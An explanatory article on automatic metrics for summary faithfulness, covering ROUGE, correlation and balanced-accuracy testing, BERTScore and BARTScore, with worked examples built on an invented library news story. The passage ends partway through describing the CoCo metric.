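# Automatic metrics for the faithfulness of summaries: how they work and how far they can be trusted

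## What faithfulness is and how a metric for it is judged

In automatic summarisation, a computer program turns a long text, the source document, into a shorter one that keeps its main content. A summary is faithful when the source supports every statement in it, a property that many papers call factual consistency. Language models write fluent summaries, but some of these change a fact in the source or add one that the source does not contain, and such errors are hard to notice without reading the source. Checking summaries by hand is slow and costs money, so researchers have built automatic metrics, which are programs that take in a summary together with another text and return a score. Developers use the scores to compare summarising systems, to pick the best of several candidate summaries and to train new models, so it matters whether summaries with high scores are in fact faithful.

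Many metrics check one claim at a time. A claim is a single statement, in practice usually one sentence of the summary. Under the strict rule in *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025), the source supports a claim only when it backs all the information in the claim, and a text of several sentences fails if any of its claims fails.

Summaries also differ in how much of the source's wording they reuse. An extractive system copies whole sentences, while an abstractive system writes new sentences that express the source's content in new words. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization*, measured the share of words in human-written summaries that also occur in the articles, using 50 articles from each of two standard news collections. The share was 83% in CNN/DailyMail, where the summaries are highlights several sentences long,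 and 61% in XSum, where a single sentence sums up each BBC article.

An invented news story shows why this matters for a metric:

> The council voted on Tuesday to close the Harbour Street library. The building needs £2 million of repairs, which the town cannot afford. Councillor Dana Price voted against the closure. The last day of lending will be 14 March.

| Name | Summary | Faithful? |
|---|---|---|
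| Paraphrase | Local politicians have decided to shut a library that is too costly to mend. | Yes |
| Reversal | The council voted on Tuesday to keep the Harbour Street library. | No |
| Copy | The council voted on Tuesday to close the Harbour Street library. | Yes |

The paraphrase shares only the words "to" and "library" with the story. The reversal repeats ten of the eleven words in the opening sentence and changes the other, which reverses the meaning. The copy is faithful because it is taken directly from the story, though it leaves out the reason for the closure.

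### Faithfulness and factuality

A summary is faithful if its source supports what it says, and factual if what it says is true. If the Harbour Street library opened in 1931 but nothing in the story supports that date, a summary that includes it is unfaithful, even though the date is correct. A summary that repeats the story's £2 million repair bill is faithful even if the reporter got the figure wrong.

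Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) give a real example in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*. A BBC article described how Zac Goldsmith became the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. The article doesn't include the year of the election, 2016, but the journalist's summary and an early GPT model's summary both gave it correctly. The model drew on parametric knowledge, which is information stored during training. Its summary also called Goldsmith "Zac Goldwin" and said he hoped to become Labour's candidate, which is neither faithful nor true.

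Harmless additions were rare in that study. For the best of the four systems whose output people assessed, 26.9% of summaries were faithful, and only a further 7.8% were unfaithful but judged true by all three annotators, who could consult Wikipedia and Google. The four systems date from 2020 or earlier, and a model with more knowledge stored in its parameters has more true details to add. *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021) distinguishes faithfulness from truth in its labels. Its annotators marked each entity in 800 summaries as supported, a factual hallucination or a non-factual hallucination. Hallucination is the field's usual word for content that the source does not support.

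Researchers disagree over whether it is a fault for a summary to add a true statement that its source doesn't contain. Maynez and colleagues would accept such an addition if it improves the summary. Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, judge a summary only against the article, so they count every addition as an error. (They also write "factuality" where others write "faithfulness", which makes the literature easy to misread.) The strict view is more practical for an automatic metric, which can then check a summary against the source document without searching elsewhere for evidence that each addition is true.

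An unfaithful statement may contradict the source, as the reversal does, or add to it, as the 1931 date does. Maynez and colleagues call an error intrinsic when it distorts material from the source and extrinsic when it brings in material from outside. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization*, define the terms slightly differently. For them an intrinsic error contradicts the source, and an extrinsic error is anything the source neither supports nor contradicts. The classification can therefore differ, as it does for one system's summary of the Goldsmith article, which called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor". Maynez and colleagues class this error as intrinsic because Khan and the office both come from the article. It would be extrinsic under Huang and colleagues' definition because the article does not settle whether Khan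 had ever held the post.

Pagnoni and colleagues sort errors more finely, into seven types. With the library story as the source, they look like this:

| Type of error | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Predicate | The action or relation | The council voted to keep the library. |
| Entity | Who or what takes part | The council voted to close the Harbour Street school. |
| Circumstance | Time, place or manner | The council voted on Friday to close the library. |
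| Coreference | A pronoun with a wrong or missing antecedent | He voted against the closure. (No man appears earlier.) |
| Discourse link | The connection between statements | The building needs repairs because the council voted to close it. |
| Out of article | Information absent from the source | The library opened in 1931. |
| Grammatical | Wording too broken to have a meaning | The library voted repairs Tuesday close. |

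The mix of errors depends on the kind of summary. In the model outputs that Pagnoni and colleagues studied, the most frequent errors were entity and coreference errors on CNN/DailyMail, and out-of-article and entity errors on XSum. A metric that catches wrong names but misses information absent from the article will therefore look better on CNN/DailyMail than on XSum.

### Why overlap with a reference cannot settle the matter

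ROUGE, which Chin-Yew Lin introduced in 2004, is the best-known score for summaries. It compares a machine's summary with a reference summary that a person wrote for the same source. ROUGE-1 counts the single words the two share, and ROUGE-2 counts the pairs of adjacent words they share. ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even if other words come between them. Precision is the share of the summary's words that the reference contains, and recall is the share of the reference's words that the summary contains. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two.

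If the reference is "The Harbour Street library is to close after a council vote", the false reversal scores higher than the true paraphrase on both ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2. The copy and the reference each have eleven words and share seven, so the copy's ROUGE-1 score is 7/11, or 0.64. The reversal loses only "close" and scores 0.55. The paraphrase shares four of its fourteen words with the reference and scores 0.32. On ROUGE-2, the reversal scores 0.30 and the paraphrase scores zero because it has no pair of words in common with the reference.

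Matching by meaning instead of spelling helps with the paraphrase but does not solve the problem of the reversal. *Arabic Financial NLP* (2026) notes that a changed number or negation can matter even when the wording around it stays highly similar. A faithful summary can also lose points because it reports a different fact from the reference. "Councillor Dana Price voted against the closure" comes straight from the story but shares only the word "the" with the reference.

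The reference may itself be unfaithful, too. Maynez and colleagues took 500 XSum articles and asked three trained annotators to mark every part of a summary that the article did not support. In 76.9% of the human-written references, all three agreed on at least one unsupported word. Of all the references, 73.1% added material from outside the article and 7.4% distorted something in it. This happens because an XSum "summary" is the introductory sentence that a journalist wrote to go above the article, and such sentences often contain true details that the text below does not repeat. A system that copies an unfaithful reference word for word therefore gets a perfect ROUGE score, while leaving out the unsupported detail lowers the score.

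### Comparing with the source

A metric can avoid the trouble with references by comparing the summary with the source document. Some formulas can compare a summary with either a reference or the source. BERTScore, for example, was designed for references, but Pagnoni and colleagues used it to compare summaries with source articles.

Scores based on shared words still depend on wording when the summary is compared with the source instead of a reference, since the reversal shares far more words with the library story than the paraphrase does. Maynez and colleagues also point out that the first sentence of any document follows from that document, so a system that always copies it would pass even a perfect test of whether the source supports the summary. They advise pairing such a test with a reference-based measure.

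Newer metrics replace word counts with one of four mechanisms. BERTScore measures embedding similarity. It uses a neural network to turn each word, in its context, into a list of numbers, then scores how similar the lists for the two texts are. BARTScore measures generation probability, which is how likely a language model is to produce the summary, word by word, given the source. AlignScore is a trained checker, a model that has learned from labelled pairs of texts to estimate whether a source supports a claim. G-Eval is an LLM judge, a general-purpose large language model given the texts and instructions to rate the summary.

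Many checkers build on research into entailment. One text entails another if a reader who accepts the first must accept the second. Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of detecting entailment.

### Correlation with human scores

To test a metric, researchers usually have people score a set of summaries, run the metric on the same set and correlate the two lists of scores. *Analyzing and Evaluating Correlation Measures in NLG Meta-Evaluation* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes the three common correlation coefficients. Each runs from −1 (complete disagreement) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (complete agreement). Suppose people scored four summaries 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a metric scored them 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 1.0.

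Pearson's r measures how closely the points fit a straight line. It is calculated as r = Σ(x − x̄)(z − z̄) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(z − z̄)²], where x is the metric's score, z is the human score and a bar marks the mean. Here, r = 1.3 / √(0.5 × 5) ≈ 0.82.

Spearman's ρ uses only the ranks. The metric ranks the summaries 1, 3, 2, 4 and people rank them 1, 2, 3, 4, so two ranks differ by one. If d is the difference between a summary's two ranks and n is the number of summaries, then ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)] = 1 − 12/60 = 0.80. This short formula holds when no scores tie.

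Kendall's τ is based on whether a metric and human raters put each pair of summaries in the same order. Four summaries make six pairs, so if the metric puts five of them in the human order and one in the opposite order, τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. A variant called τ-b adjusts for ties, which are frequent in faithfulness ratings because many summaries receive the top mark. Gao and colleagues report a tie ratio of 0.67 for consistency with the source in SummEval, a widely used set of human ratings.

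The result also depends on how one groups the scores. Bhandari, Gour and colleagues (2020), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization*, define summary-level correlation as follows: for each source document, correlate the scores of the different systems' summaries, then average over documents. For system-level correlation one first averages each system's scores over all documents and then correlates the averages. Some papers instead pool every summary into one long list, which Gao and colleagues call global grouping. Three systems and two articles are enough to make the levels disagree:

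| | System A | System B | System C | Pearson's r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human scores, both articles | 1 | 2 | 3 | |
| Metric, article 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0.5 |
| Metric, article 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0.5 |
| Metric, average | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 1.0 |

The summary-level correlation is 0.5, but the system-level correlation is 1.0 because the metric's mistakes on single articles cancel out. The metric may therefore be good enough for a developer choosing between systems, but it is not good enough for someone deciding whether a particular summary is safe to publish.

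System-level figures also have weaknesses, since they rest on few data points. Gao and colleagues ranked 32 metrics on one random half of the data, then on the other. The two rankings agreed at 0.77 with global grouping and Pearson's r, but only at 0.49 with system-level grouping and either Spearman's ρ or Kendall's τ. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) restricted the comparison to pairs of systems with the small score differences that are common in practice, and ROUGE's correlation with human judgements of overall quality fell to nearly zero.

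ROUGE correlates only weakly with human judgments of faithfulness. Maynez and colleagues found Spearman correlations of 0.16 to 0.20 for its variants and 0.19 for BERTScore against references, compared with 0.43 for an entailment model that used the source. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* (2020) reports Pearson correlations of 0.29 and 0.13 for ROUGE-1 on two datasets. Pagnoni and colleagues obtained 0.12 to 0.14 with a partial correlation, which removes agreement due only to which system and dataset a summary belongs to. Without this correction, a metric could get a higher correlation just by distinguishing the datasets, because 92% of the XSum outputs in their data contained an error, against 43% for CNN/DailyMail. Even so, according to *A review of faithfulness metrics for hallucination assessment in Large Language Models* (2025), word-overlap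 scores remain popular for judging faithfulness.

### Balanced accuracy

Other tests require a metric to label each claim as supported or unsupported. Plain accuracy is misleading when one label is much more common. Suppose 90 of 100 claims are supported. A metric that accepts every claim has a plain accuracy of 90%, even though it detects no errors. Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive rate (the share of supported claims that the metric accepts) and the true negative rate (the share of unsupported claims that it rejects), so this metric scores (100% + 0%)/2 = 50%. A metric that accepts 72 of the 90 supported claims and rejects 7 of the 10 unsupported ones has rates of 80% and 70%. Its balanced accuracy is higher, at 75%, although its plain accuracy is lower, at 79%. *SummaC* (2021), a benchmark of six datasets, adopted balanced accuracy because the share of positive examples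 ranged from 6% in one dataset to 91% in another.

Two metrics with the same balanced accuracy can still make very different errors. A metric that accepts 90% of supported claims and rejects 60% of unsupported ones scores 75%, as does one with those rates reversed, but the first lets through 40% of unsupported claims and the second only 10%. Godbole and Jia found a similar case on ExpertQA, a set of answers to questions. GPT-4-turbo accepted 68% of the supported claims and rejected 53% of the unsupported ones, while Bespoke-7B, a trained checker with the same balanced accuracy, had nearly the opposite rates.

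A verdict also needs a threshold, the score above which a claim counts as supported. In *SummaC*, each dataset has its own threshold, chosen on validation examples. Godbole and Jia use 0.5 for their main comparison, and later tune the threshold on human-labelled examples to bring a metric's estimate of a system's error rate closer to the human one. Raising the threshold accepts fewer unsupported claims but rejects more supported ones, and no threshold can correct a metric that scores an unsupported claim above a supported one. If a metric gives the copy 0.95, the reversal 0.90 and the paraphrase 0.60, every threshold that accepts the paraphrase also accepts the reversal.

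## BERTScore: comparing words by the similarity of their embeddings

ROUGE gives no credit for "shut" when the reference has "close". BERTScore gives partial credit, based on how similar a neural network's representations of the two words are. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019) show the need for this in *BERTScore* with the reference "people like foreign cars". BLEU, the usual word-overlap score for translations, rates "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars", although only the second means the same as the reference.

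### Contextual embeddings and cosine similarity

An embedding is a vector, or list of numbers, that represents a word. Older methods gave each word one fixed embedding. BERT, a language model from 2018, computes contextual embeddings, which also depend on the surrounding words. For example, "close" gets different vectors in "voted to close the library" and "a café close to the library". BERT works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a new vector for every token, and BERTScore uses the vectors from one chosen layer.

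Cosine similarity measures how nearly two vectors point in the same direction. It is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths: cos(u, v) = u·v / (|u||v|). For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) this is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. The value is 1 for the same direction, 0 for a right angle and −1 for opposite directions.

BERT learns by guessing hidden words from their context, so words that fit the same contexts tend to get similar vectors, even when their meanings are opposite. For example, both "close" and "keep" fit the gap in "The council voted to ___ the library".

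### How the score works

BERTScore first computes an embedding for every token in the summary and in the comparison text. It then matches each token to the most similar token in the other text. The matching is greedy, meaning that a token takes its best match even if another token has already taken it. The score is the average similarity of these matches. If the comparison text has tokens x₁ to xₖ and the summary has tokens y₁ to yₘ, then:

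- Precision: P = (1/m) Σⱼ maxᵢ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)
- Recall: R = (1/k) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ)
- F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The table below uses the library story to illustrate the arithmetic, with invented similarities. The columns are five content words from the story's opening sentence, and the rows are the four content words from a shorter sentence that reverses its meaning, "The council voted to keep the library".

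| | council | voted | Tuesday | close | library |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| council | **0.98** | 0.38 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.48 |
| voted | 0.38 | **0.97** | 0.40 | 0.46 | 0.30 |
| keep | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.32 | **0.85** | 0.41 |
| library | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.39 | **0.98** |

Precision is the average of the highest values in each row, (0.98 + 0.97 + 0.85 + 0.98) / 4 = 0.945. Recall is the average of the highest values in each column, (0.98 + 0.97 + 0.40 + 0.85 + 0.98) / 5 = 0.836. Recall is lower because the reversal has no good match for "Tuesday". F1 is 0.887.

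The four content words of a true paraphrase, "Politicians decided to shut the library", might have best matches of 0.75, 0.80, 0.89 and 0.96. Its precision would then be 0.85, so the false summary, at 0.945, scores almost 0.1 higher than the true one. Changing "keep" back to "close", with a similarity of 0.98, would raise the false summary's precision only to 0.978. Ignoring small changes in the neighbouring tokens' embeddings, the penalty for one wrong token is the fall in its best similarity divided by the number of tokens. In a summary of eleven tokens, the same mistake would lower precision by about 0.01.

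Zhang and colleagues also offer an optional weighting by inverse document frequency (idf), which makes rare words count for more. A token that appears in a share p of the test set's reference sentences has a weight of −log p. A token found in 1% of them has a weight of 4.6, twice that of a token found in 10%. Weighted recall is Σᵢ idf(xᵢ) maxⱼ cos(xᵢ, yⱼ) / Σᵢ idf(xᵢ). The weighting penalizes a wrong surname more heavily, but it does little to penalize a wrong "not", because "not" is common.

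Raw scores tend to fall in a narrow range, which makes them hard to interpret. To spread them out, Zhang and colleagues score a million random sentence pairs for each language and model and use the average, b, as a baseline. The rescaled score is (score − b) / (1 − b). With a baseline of 0.5, the reversal's precision would become 0.89 and the paraphrase's 0.70. Rescaling cannot correct a wrong ranking because it never changes the order of two summaries.

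### What the original tests covered

Zhang and colleagues validated BERTScore on the outputs of 363 systems, of which 351 translated text and 12 captioned images. They compared each output with human-written references and did not test whether summaries were faithful to their source documents.

For single sentences translated from German to English, BERTScore's F1 had a Kendall correlation of 0.550 with human judgements, compared with 0.415 for BLEU. Across the 12 captioning systems, recall had a Pearson correlation of 0.888 with the share of captions that people judged at least as good as human ones, while precision had a correlation of −0.105. Recall is higher when a caption covers more of what the references mention, but a faithful summary may leave out most of its source.

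### Using the source as the comparison text

To use BERTScore for faithfulness, one can replace the reference with the source document. Precision then measures whether each summary token has a similar token in the source. Recall measures how much of the source the summary covers, so it penalises short summaries.

*Using Similarity to Evaluate Factual Consistency in Summaries* (Ye, Simpson and Santos Rodriguez, 2024) compared scoring summaries against references with scoring them against sources, on a benchmark of news summaries from nine datasets. The sources averaged 573 tokens and the summaries 50. Against references, BERTScore's balanced accuracy was 50%, no better than guessing. Against sources, it was 76% with precision, 71% with F1 and 63% with recall. ROUGE-2, which matches pairs of consecutive words, also reached 71% against sources, so matching by meaning added only about five points.

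When the source is long, a false sentence can score well because the best matches for neighbouring words can come from different sentences. "The council voted on 14 March to close the library" is false, since 14 March is the last day of lending, but every word in it has a close match in the story. *Arabic Financial NLP* describes the equivalent error for company reports, which is attaching a correct amount to the wrong measure.

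In *FFCI*, Koto, Baldwin and Lau (2020) tried to limit this by comparing each summary sentence with one source sentence at a time and averaging the three highest F1 scores. On the 2,000 XSum summaries that Maynez and colleagues had labelled, comparing a summary with the whole article gave a Pearson correlation of −0.03 with human judgements, and comparing sentence by sentence gave 0.18. Koto and colleagues then searched the layers of 19 language models, because the recommended layer had been chosen using translation tests. With layer 10 of RoBERTa-base, the correlation rose to 0.48.

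That is the best case for BERTScore as a measure of faithfulness, but Koto and colleagues chose the layer using the same summaries on which they reported the result. *QAFactEval* (2021) tested their version more widely. The Spearman correlation was 0.45 on the data from Maynez and colleagues but only 0.20 on a different set of XSum summaries. Most of the gain therefore disappeared on other summaries of the same kind.

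### Results on faithfulness data

When Yuan, Neubig and Liu (2021), in *BARTScore*, compared metrics, they knew of no earlier evidence that matching metrics such as BERTScore could judge faithfulness. Two of their test sets came from *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, the paper that introduced a question-based metric called QAGS. QAGS-CNN has 235 machine summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles, and QAGS-XSum has 239 of XSum articles. The Pearson correlations with human judgements were:

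| Metric | QAGS-CNN | QAGS-XSum |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.338 | −0.008 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.459 | 0.097 |
| BERTScore | 0.576 | 0.024 |
| QAGS | 0.545 | 0.175 |

BERTScore is the best of these four on QAGS-CNN, but its scores have almost no relation to human judgement on QAGS-XSum. The most likely reason is that the summaries differ in how much they copy. When a summariser takes most of its wording from the article, its faithful sentences match the article almost token for token and different wording is often a mistake, so similarity tracks faithfulness fairly well. In XSum's style, faithful sentences also depart from the article's wording, so a low score can mean either an error or a good paraphrase.

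Katwe and colleagues measured how much copying can differ. In summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles by a BART model trained on that dataset, 97% of the words also occurred in the article. In summaries of XSum articles by a Pegasus model trained on XSum, 68% did. The QAGS summaries come from other systems, but ROUGE-2's correlation also falls, which fits the explanation.

The human judgements differ as well. *Asking and Answering Questions to Evaluate the Factual Consistency of Summaries* reports agreement between raters of 0.51 on the CNN/DailyMail summaries and 0.34 on the XSum ones, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Noisier judgements lower the correlation that any metric can reach. The XSum raters also read each article with its reference sentence restored at the top, so they could count a detail as supported even if it appeared only in that sentence.

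Copying does not explain every result. SummEval's summaries also come from CNN/DailyMail articles, but Yuan and colleagues found that BERTScore's Spearman correlation with the dataset's human consistency ratings was 0.110. ROUGE-1 reached 0.160 for consistency, and BERTScore reached 0.312 for informativeness. BERTScore's low correlation for consistency is probably due in part to the many tied ratings, which leave few differences for a metric to rank. The choice of comparison text and layer may also matter, since the version in *QAFactEval* that compares summaries with the source article reached 0.26 on the same dataset.

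BERTScore did better on an easier task. Yuan and colleagues tested it on 373 source sentences, each with one correct and one incorrect summary sentence. It ranked the correct one higher 71% of the time, compared with 84% for people and 50% for guessing.

### Negation, opposites and swapped names

The invented reversal has real counterparts. Anghinoni and Sanchez (2026), in *FactSim*, used BERTScore to compare short sentences with "The car is fast":

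| Sentence | Same meaning? | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| The car is slow | No | 0.94 |
| The car is quick | Yes | 0.93 |
| The car is not fast | No | 0.90 |
| The car is not slow | Yes | 0.88 |

Both contradictions score higher than "not slow", and "slow" even scores higher than "quick". These are only a few toy sentences, but larger tests have found the same problem. *BLEU, METEOR, BERTScore* (2021) reports an average BERTScore of 0.85 for translations in which one wrong word reversed the sentiment. In *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems*, Anschütz, Lozano and Groh (2023) review several studies in which BERTScore and similar metrics were barely sensitive to negation. They attribute this to BERT, which often fills a gap with the same word whether or not the sentence contains "not".

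More training can make a metric more sensitive to negation, but may make it less sensitive to other errors. Anschütz and colleagues trained a sentence-embedding model on tens of thousands of negated and paraphrased pairs. On a set of deliberately damaged translations, its sensitivity to negation rose from 0.14 to 0.65, where a higher number means a larger drop in score, but its sensitivity to replaced names fell from 0.12 to 0.04.

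Swapped names are hard for BERTScore because every word still has an exact counterpart, and only the context differs. Zhang and colleagues measured how often a metric scores a true paraphrase above a false one, including on pairs with swapped words such as "Flights from New York to Florida" and "Flights from Florida to New York". BERTScore's F1 did so 76% of the time on ordinary question pairs and 69% on pairs with swapped words, while ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap, fell from 74% to 54%. A BERT classifier trained on such swaps reached 83%.

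BERTScore can also miss wrong numbers. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) describes a search for harmful edits that BERTScore fails to penalise. One edit changed "seven" coworkers to "eight" and raised the score by 0.28%. Because the search looked for failures, it doesn't show how common they are.

Newer trained metrics for translation also have trouble with names. *REBEAL* (2026) tested whether the gap between a metric's score with a reference and its score without one could reveal errors. The gap was a good sign of copied or unrelated text, but it detected swapped names no better than chance for xCOMET-XXL, a large metric.

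### How researchers use it now

Recent papers often use BERTScore to measure other qualities of a summary and report a separate metric for faithfulness. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) uses it for relevance and coherence, and measures factual consistency with a trained hallucination detector. *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization* (2026) lists it with ROUGE under generation quality and uses five other metrics, including AlignScore, for faithfulness. *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (2025) argues that there is no value in using BERTScore to compare its models' summaries with the references, because the references were less consistent with the articles than the models' summaries were.

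Research on hallucination still uses BERTScore in the older way. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) lists it among the metrics for evaluating hallucination, though it describes it as a measure of similarity. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation* (2025) tests whether repeating key sentences of a paper in the prompt improves a model's summary. It uses BERTScore and other measures to compare the summaries with the paper's abstract and with the repeated sentences, taking a higher score to show closer alignment with that context. But a summary can score higher against the repeated sentences just by reusing their words, even if it gets a number or a name wrong.

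Comparing whole sentences with the source is better supported than comparing words. SBERTScore, which Ye and colleagues introduced, gives each sentence a single embedding, matches each summary sentence to the most similar source sentence and averages the similarities. Its balanced accuracy was 78%, two points above BERTScore's, and like BERTScore it needs no labelled examples of unfaithful summaries. It is also about three times as fast as SummaC's entailment-based metrics. *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics* (2026) uses SBERTScore together with other metrics and treats none of them as reliable alone.

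## BARTScore: asking how probable the summary is given the source

BERTScore matches words one at a time, so a false sentence can score well if each of its words has a close match somewhere in the source. BARTScore, which Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2021, scores the words in sequence. It gives the source to a language model that can write summaries and measures how probable the summary is as the model's output. The assumption is that a faithful summary will be more probable than an unfaithful one.

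### From word probabilities to a score

BART is a sequence-to-sequence model, meaning it takes in one text and produces another. Its encoder turns the input into vectors, and its decoder uses these and the tokens written so far to give every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The model writes a summary by repeatedly picking a probable token and adding it to the text. To score an existing summary, a program feeds in that summary's tokens instead and records the probability the model gives each one.

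The probability of a summary y with m tokens, given a source x, is the product of these values:

p(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | y₁, x) · … · p(yₘ | y₁…yₘ₋₁, x)

BARTScore adds up their logarithms, each with a weight ωₜ:

BARTScore = Σₜ ωₜ log p(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁, x)

Yuan and colleagues tried ignoring common function words and giving rare words more weight, but neither beat equal weights. With equal weights of ωₜ = 1/m, the score is the average log-probability per token. It is never above zero, and values closer to zero are better.

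The probabilities below are invented, with the library story as the source:

| Summary | Probability of each token | Average log |
|---|---|---|
| The council voted to close the library | 0.6, 0.7, 0.5, 0.9, 0.8, 0.9, 0.6 | −0.36 |
| The council voted to keep the library | 0.6, 0.7, 0.5, 0.9, 0.01, 0.9, 0.6 | −0.98 |
| Politicians decided to shut the library | 0.02, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9, 0.6 | −1.54 |

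The method works in the first two rows. "Keep" is so improbable after the story that this one word pulls down the whole average. Logarithms have no lower limit, so a single bad word can lower the score far more than it does in BERTScore. But the method fails in the third row, where the true paraphrase scores below the false reversal. The model gives the paraphrase's words low probabilities because they differ from the story's own wording.

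*Toward Human-Like Evaluation for Natural Language Generation with Error Analysis* (Lu, Ding and colleagues, 2022) reports log-probabilities for words in a faulty translation, scored against the reference "Mike goes to the bookstore with my friend on Thursday". The wrong name, "Jerry", has a log-probability of −15.90. The wrong day, "Friday", has −4.78, only slightly lower than the −4.69 of "friend", which is correct but lacks the word "my" before it.

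### Four directions

The same formula can score any text given any other, and Yuan and colleagues describe four uses:

| Direction | Name | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|
| Source to summary | Faithfulness | The summary is probable given the source |
| Reference to summary | Precision | The summary is probable given the reference |
| Summary to reference | Recall | The reference is probable given the summary |
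| Both of the last two, averaged | F score | The summary and reference overlap in meaning |

Only the first direction measures faithfulness, because the other three use a reference instead of the source. Its sum covers only the summary's tokens, so leaving out most of the source does not directly lower the score.

### Variants and results

The plain version uses BART as it was first trained, to restore damaged text. The second uses a BART model fine-tuned, or trained further, to write summaries of CNN/DailyMail articles. The third fine-tunes that model again on 30,000 examples from a paraphrase collection. The last adds prompts, short phrases such as "in short" placed before the summary. It scores the summary with each of 70 prompts and averages the results.

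Yuan and colleagues tested these versions on four sets of human judgements. One of these, Rank19, is the set of paired correct and incorrect summaries on which BERTScore gave the correct summary the higher score 71% of the time.

| Version | Rank19 (accuracy) | QAGS-CNN (Pearson) | QAGS-XSum (Pearson) | SummEval consistency (Spearman) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.684 | 0.661 | 0.009 | 0.311 |
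| CNN/DailyMail | 0.836 | 0.735 | 0.184 | 0.382 |
| CNN/DailyMail, then paraphrases | 0.788 | 0.680 | 0.074 | 0.401 |
| CNN/DailyMail with prompts | 0.796 | 0.719 | 0.094 | 0.378 |
| Human | 0.839 | – | – | – |

Training BARTScore on summaries improves it the most and brings it close to the human result on Rank19. Rank19 suits the method because both sentences in a pair summarise the same source sentence, so differences in topic don't affect the comparison.

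The correlation on QAGS-XSum is low even for the best version. One reason may be that the scoring model was trained to summarise CNN/DailyMail articles rather than XSum articles. *How Far are We from Robust Long Abstractive Summarization?* (2022) reports that BARTScore agrees better with human judgements when its model has been fine-tuned on the same kind of text as the test. Another possible reason is that a BART model wrote the QAGS-XSum summaries. That model found the errors in them probable enough to generate, so another BART model may well give them a high probability too.

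An experiment in *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* supports this second explanation. The experiment used two sizes of BART and two of T5, another sequence-to-sequence model, all trained on CNN/DailyMail, both to write summaries and to score them. Each model gave its own summaries the highest score. A developer comparing a BART summariser with a T5 one should therefore not rely on a BART-based score alone.

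Training on paraphrases lowers BARTScore's results on Rank19 and both QAGS sets, though it slightly improves them on SummEval. Yuan and colleagues point out that a summary is not a paraphrase of its document. A summary omits most of the document's content, whereas a model trained on paraphrases learns to assign high probability to text that keeps all of it.

Nearly all the prompts improved BARTScore's agreement with human ratings of shared content, but only a few improved its agreement with ratings of faithfulness, and averaging over all the prompts made agreement on faithfulness worse. This is probably because a prompt such as "in short" makes summary-like wording more probable whether or not the source supports it.

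BARTScore ranks in the middle on other benchmarks. These often use ROC AUC, the probability that a random faithful text scores above a random unfaithful one, where 50% is chance. In *TRUE* (2022), which averages this figure over 11 datasets, BARTScore came fourth, behind three metrics that each exceeded 80%. *BUMP* (2022) uses pairs of summaries that differ by a single error. The metrics it tested, including BARTScore, scored between 50% and 70% on these pairs, but mostly between 70% and 90% on two older datasets.

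### Why a probable summary may be unsupported

A token's log-probability can be split into two parts:

log p(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁, x) = log p(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁) + log [p(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁, x) / p(yₜ | y₁…yₜ₋₁)]

The log-probability that BARTScore uses for each token can be split into two parts. The first, called the language prior, is how probable the token is without the source, which depends on how common the wording is. The second is how much the source raises or lowers that probability. Only the second part relates to whether the source supports the summary, but BARTScore adds the two together, so a false statement in common wording can score higher than a true one in unusual wording.

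Xie, Sun and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in *Factual Consistency Evaluation for Text Summarization via Counterfactual Estimation* with a source about red maple leaves. A model may still give "green" a high probability if "green leaves" was a frequent phrase in the training data.

The human ratings also show that the score mixes faithfulness with other qualities. Yuan and colleagues use the source-to-summary score for coherence and fluency as well as faithfulness. On SummEval, the CNN/DailyMail version correlates more strongly with ratings of coherence (0.448) than with ratings of consistency (0.382). A low score is also ambiguous, because tokens with low generation probability are more often new wording as well as more often wrong, according to earlier evidence cited in *How Far are We from Robust Long Abstractive Summarization?*

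The source still constrains the score. In *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation*, random strings of common phrases beat real text when a language model scored them without a source. The same trick did not work on summarisation metrics, including BARTScore.

### Removing the effect of common wording

Xie and colleagues designed CoCo, short for Counterfactual Consistency, to isolate the source's contribution. It works in four steps:

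1. Select the summary's key tokens, such as nouns and verbs. Words like "the" are usually probable and would swamp the result.
2. Mask the parts of the source that are relevant to those tokens.
3. Run the scoring model twice, once with the full source x and once with the masked source x′, and record each key token's probability.
4. Average the differences over the set of key tokens, K.

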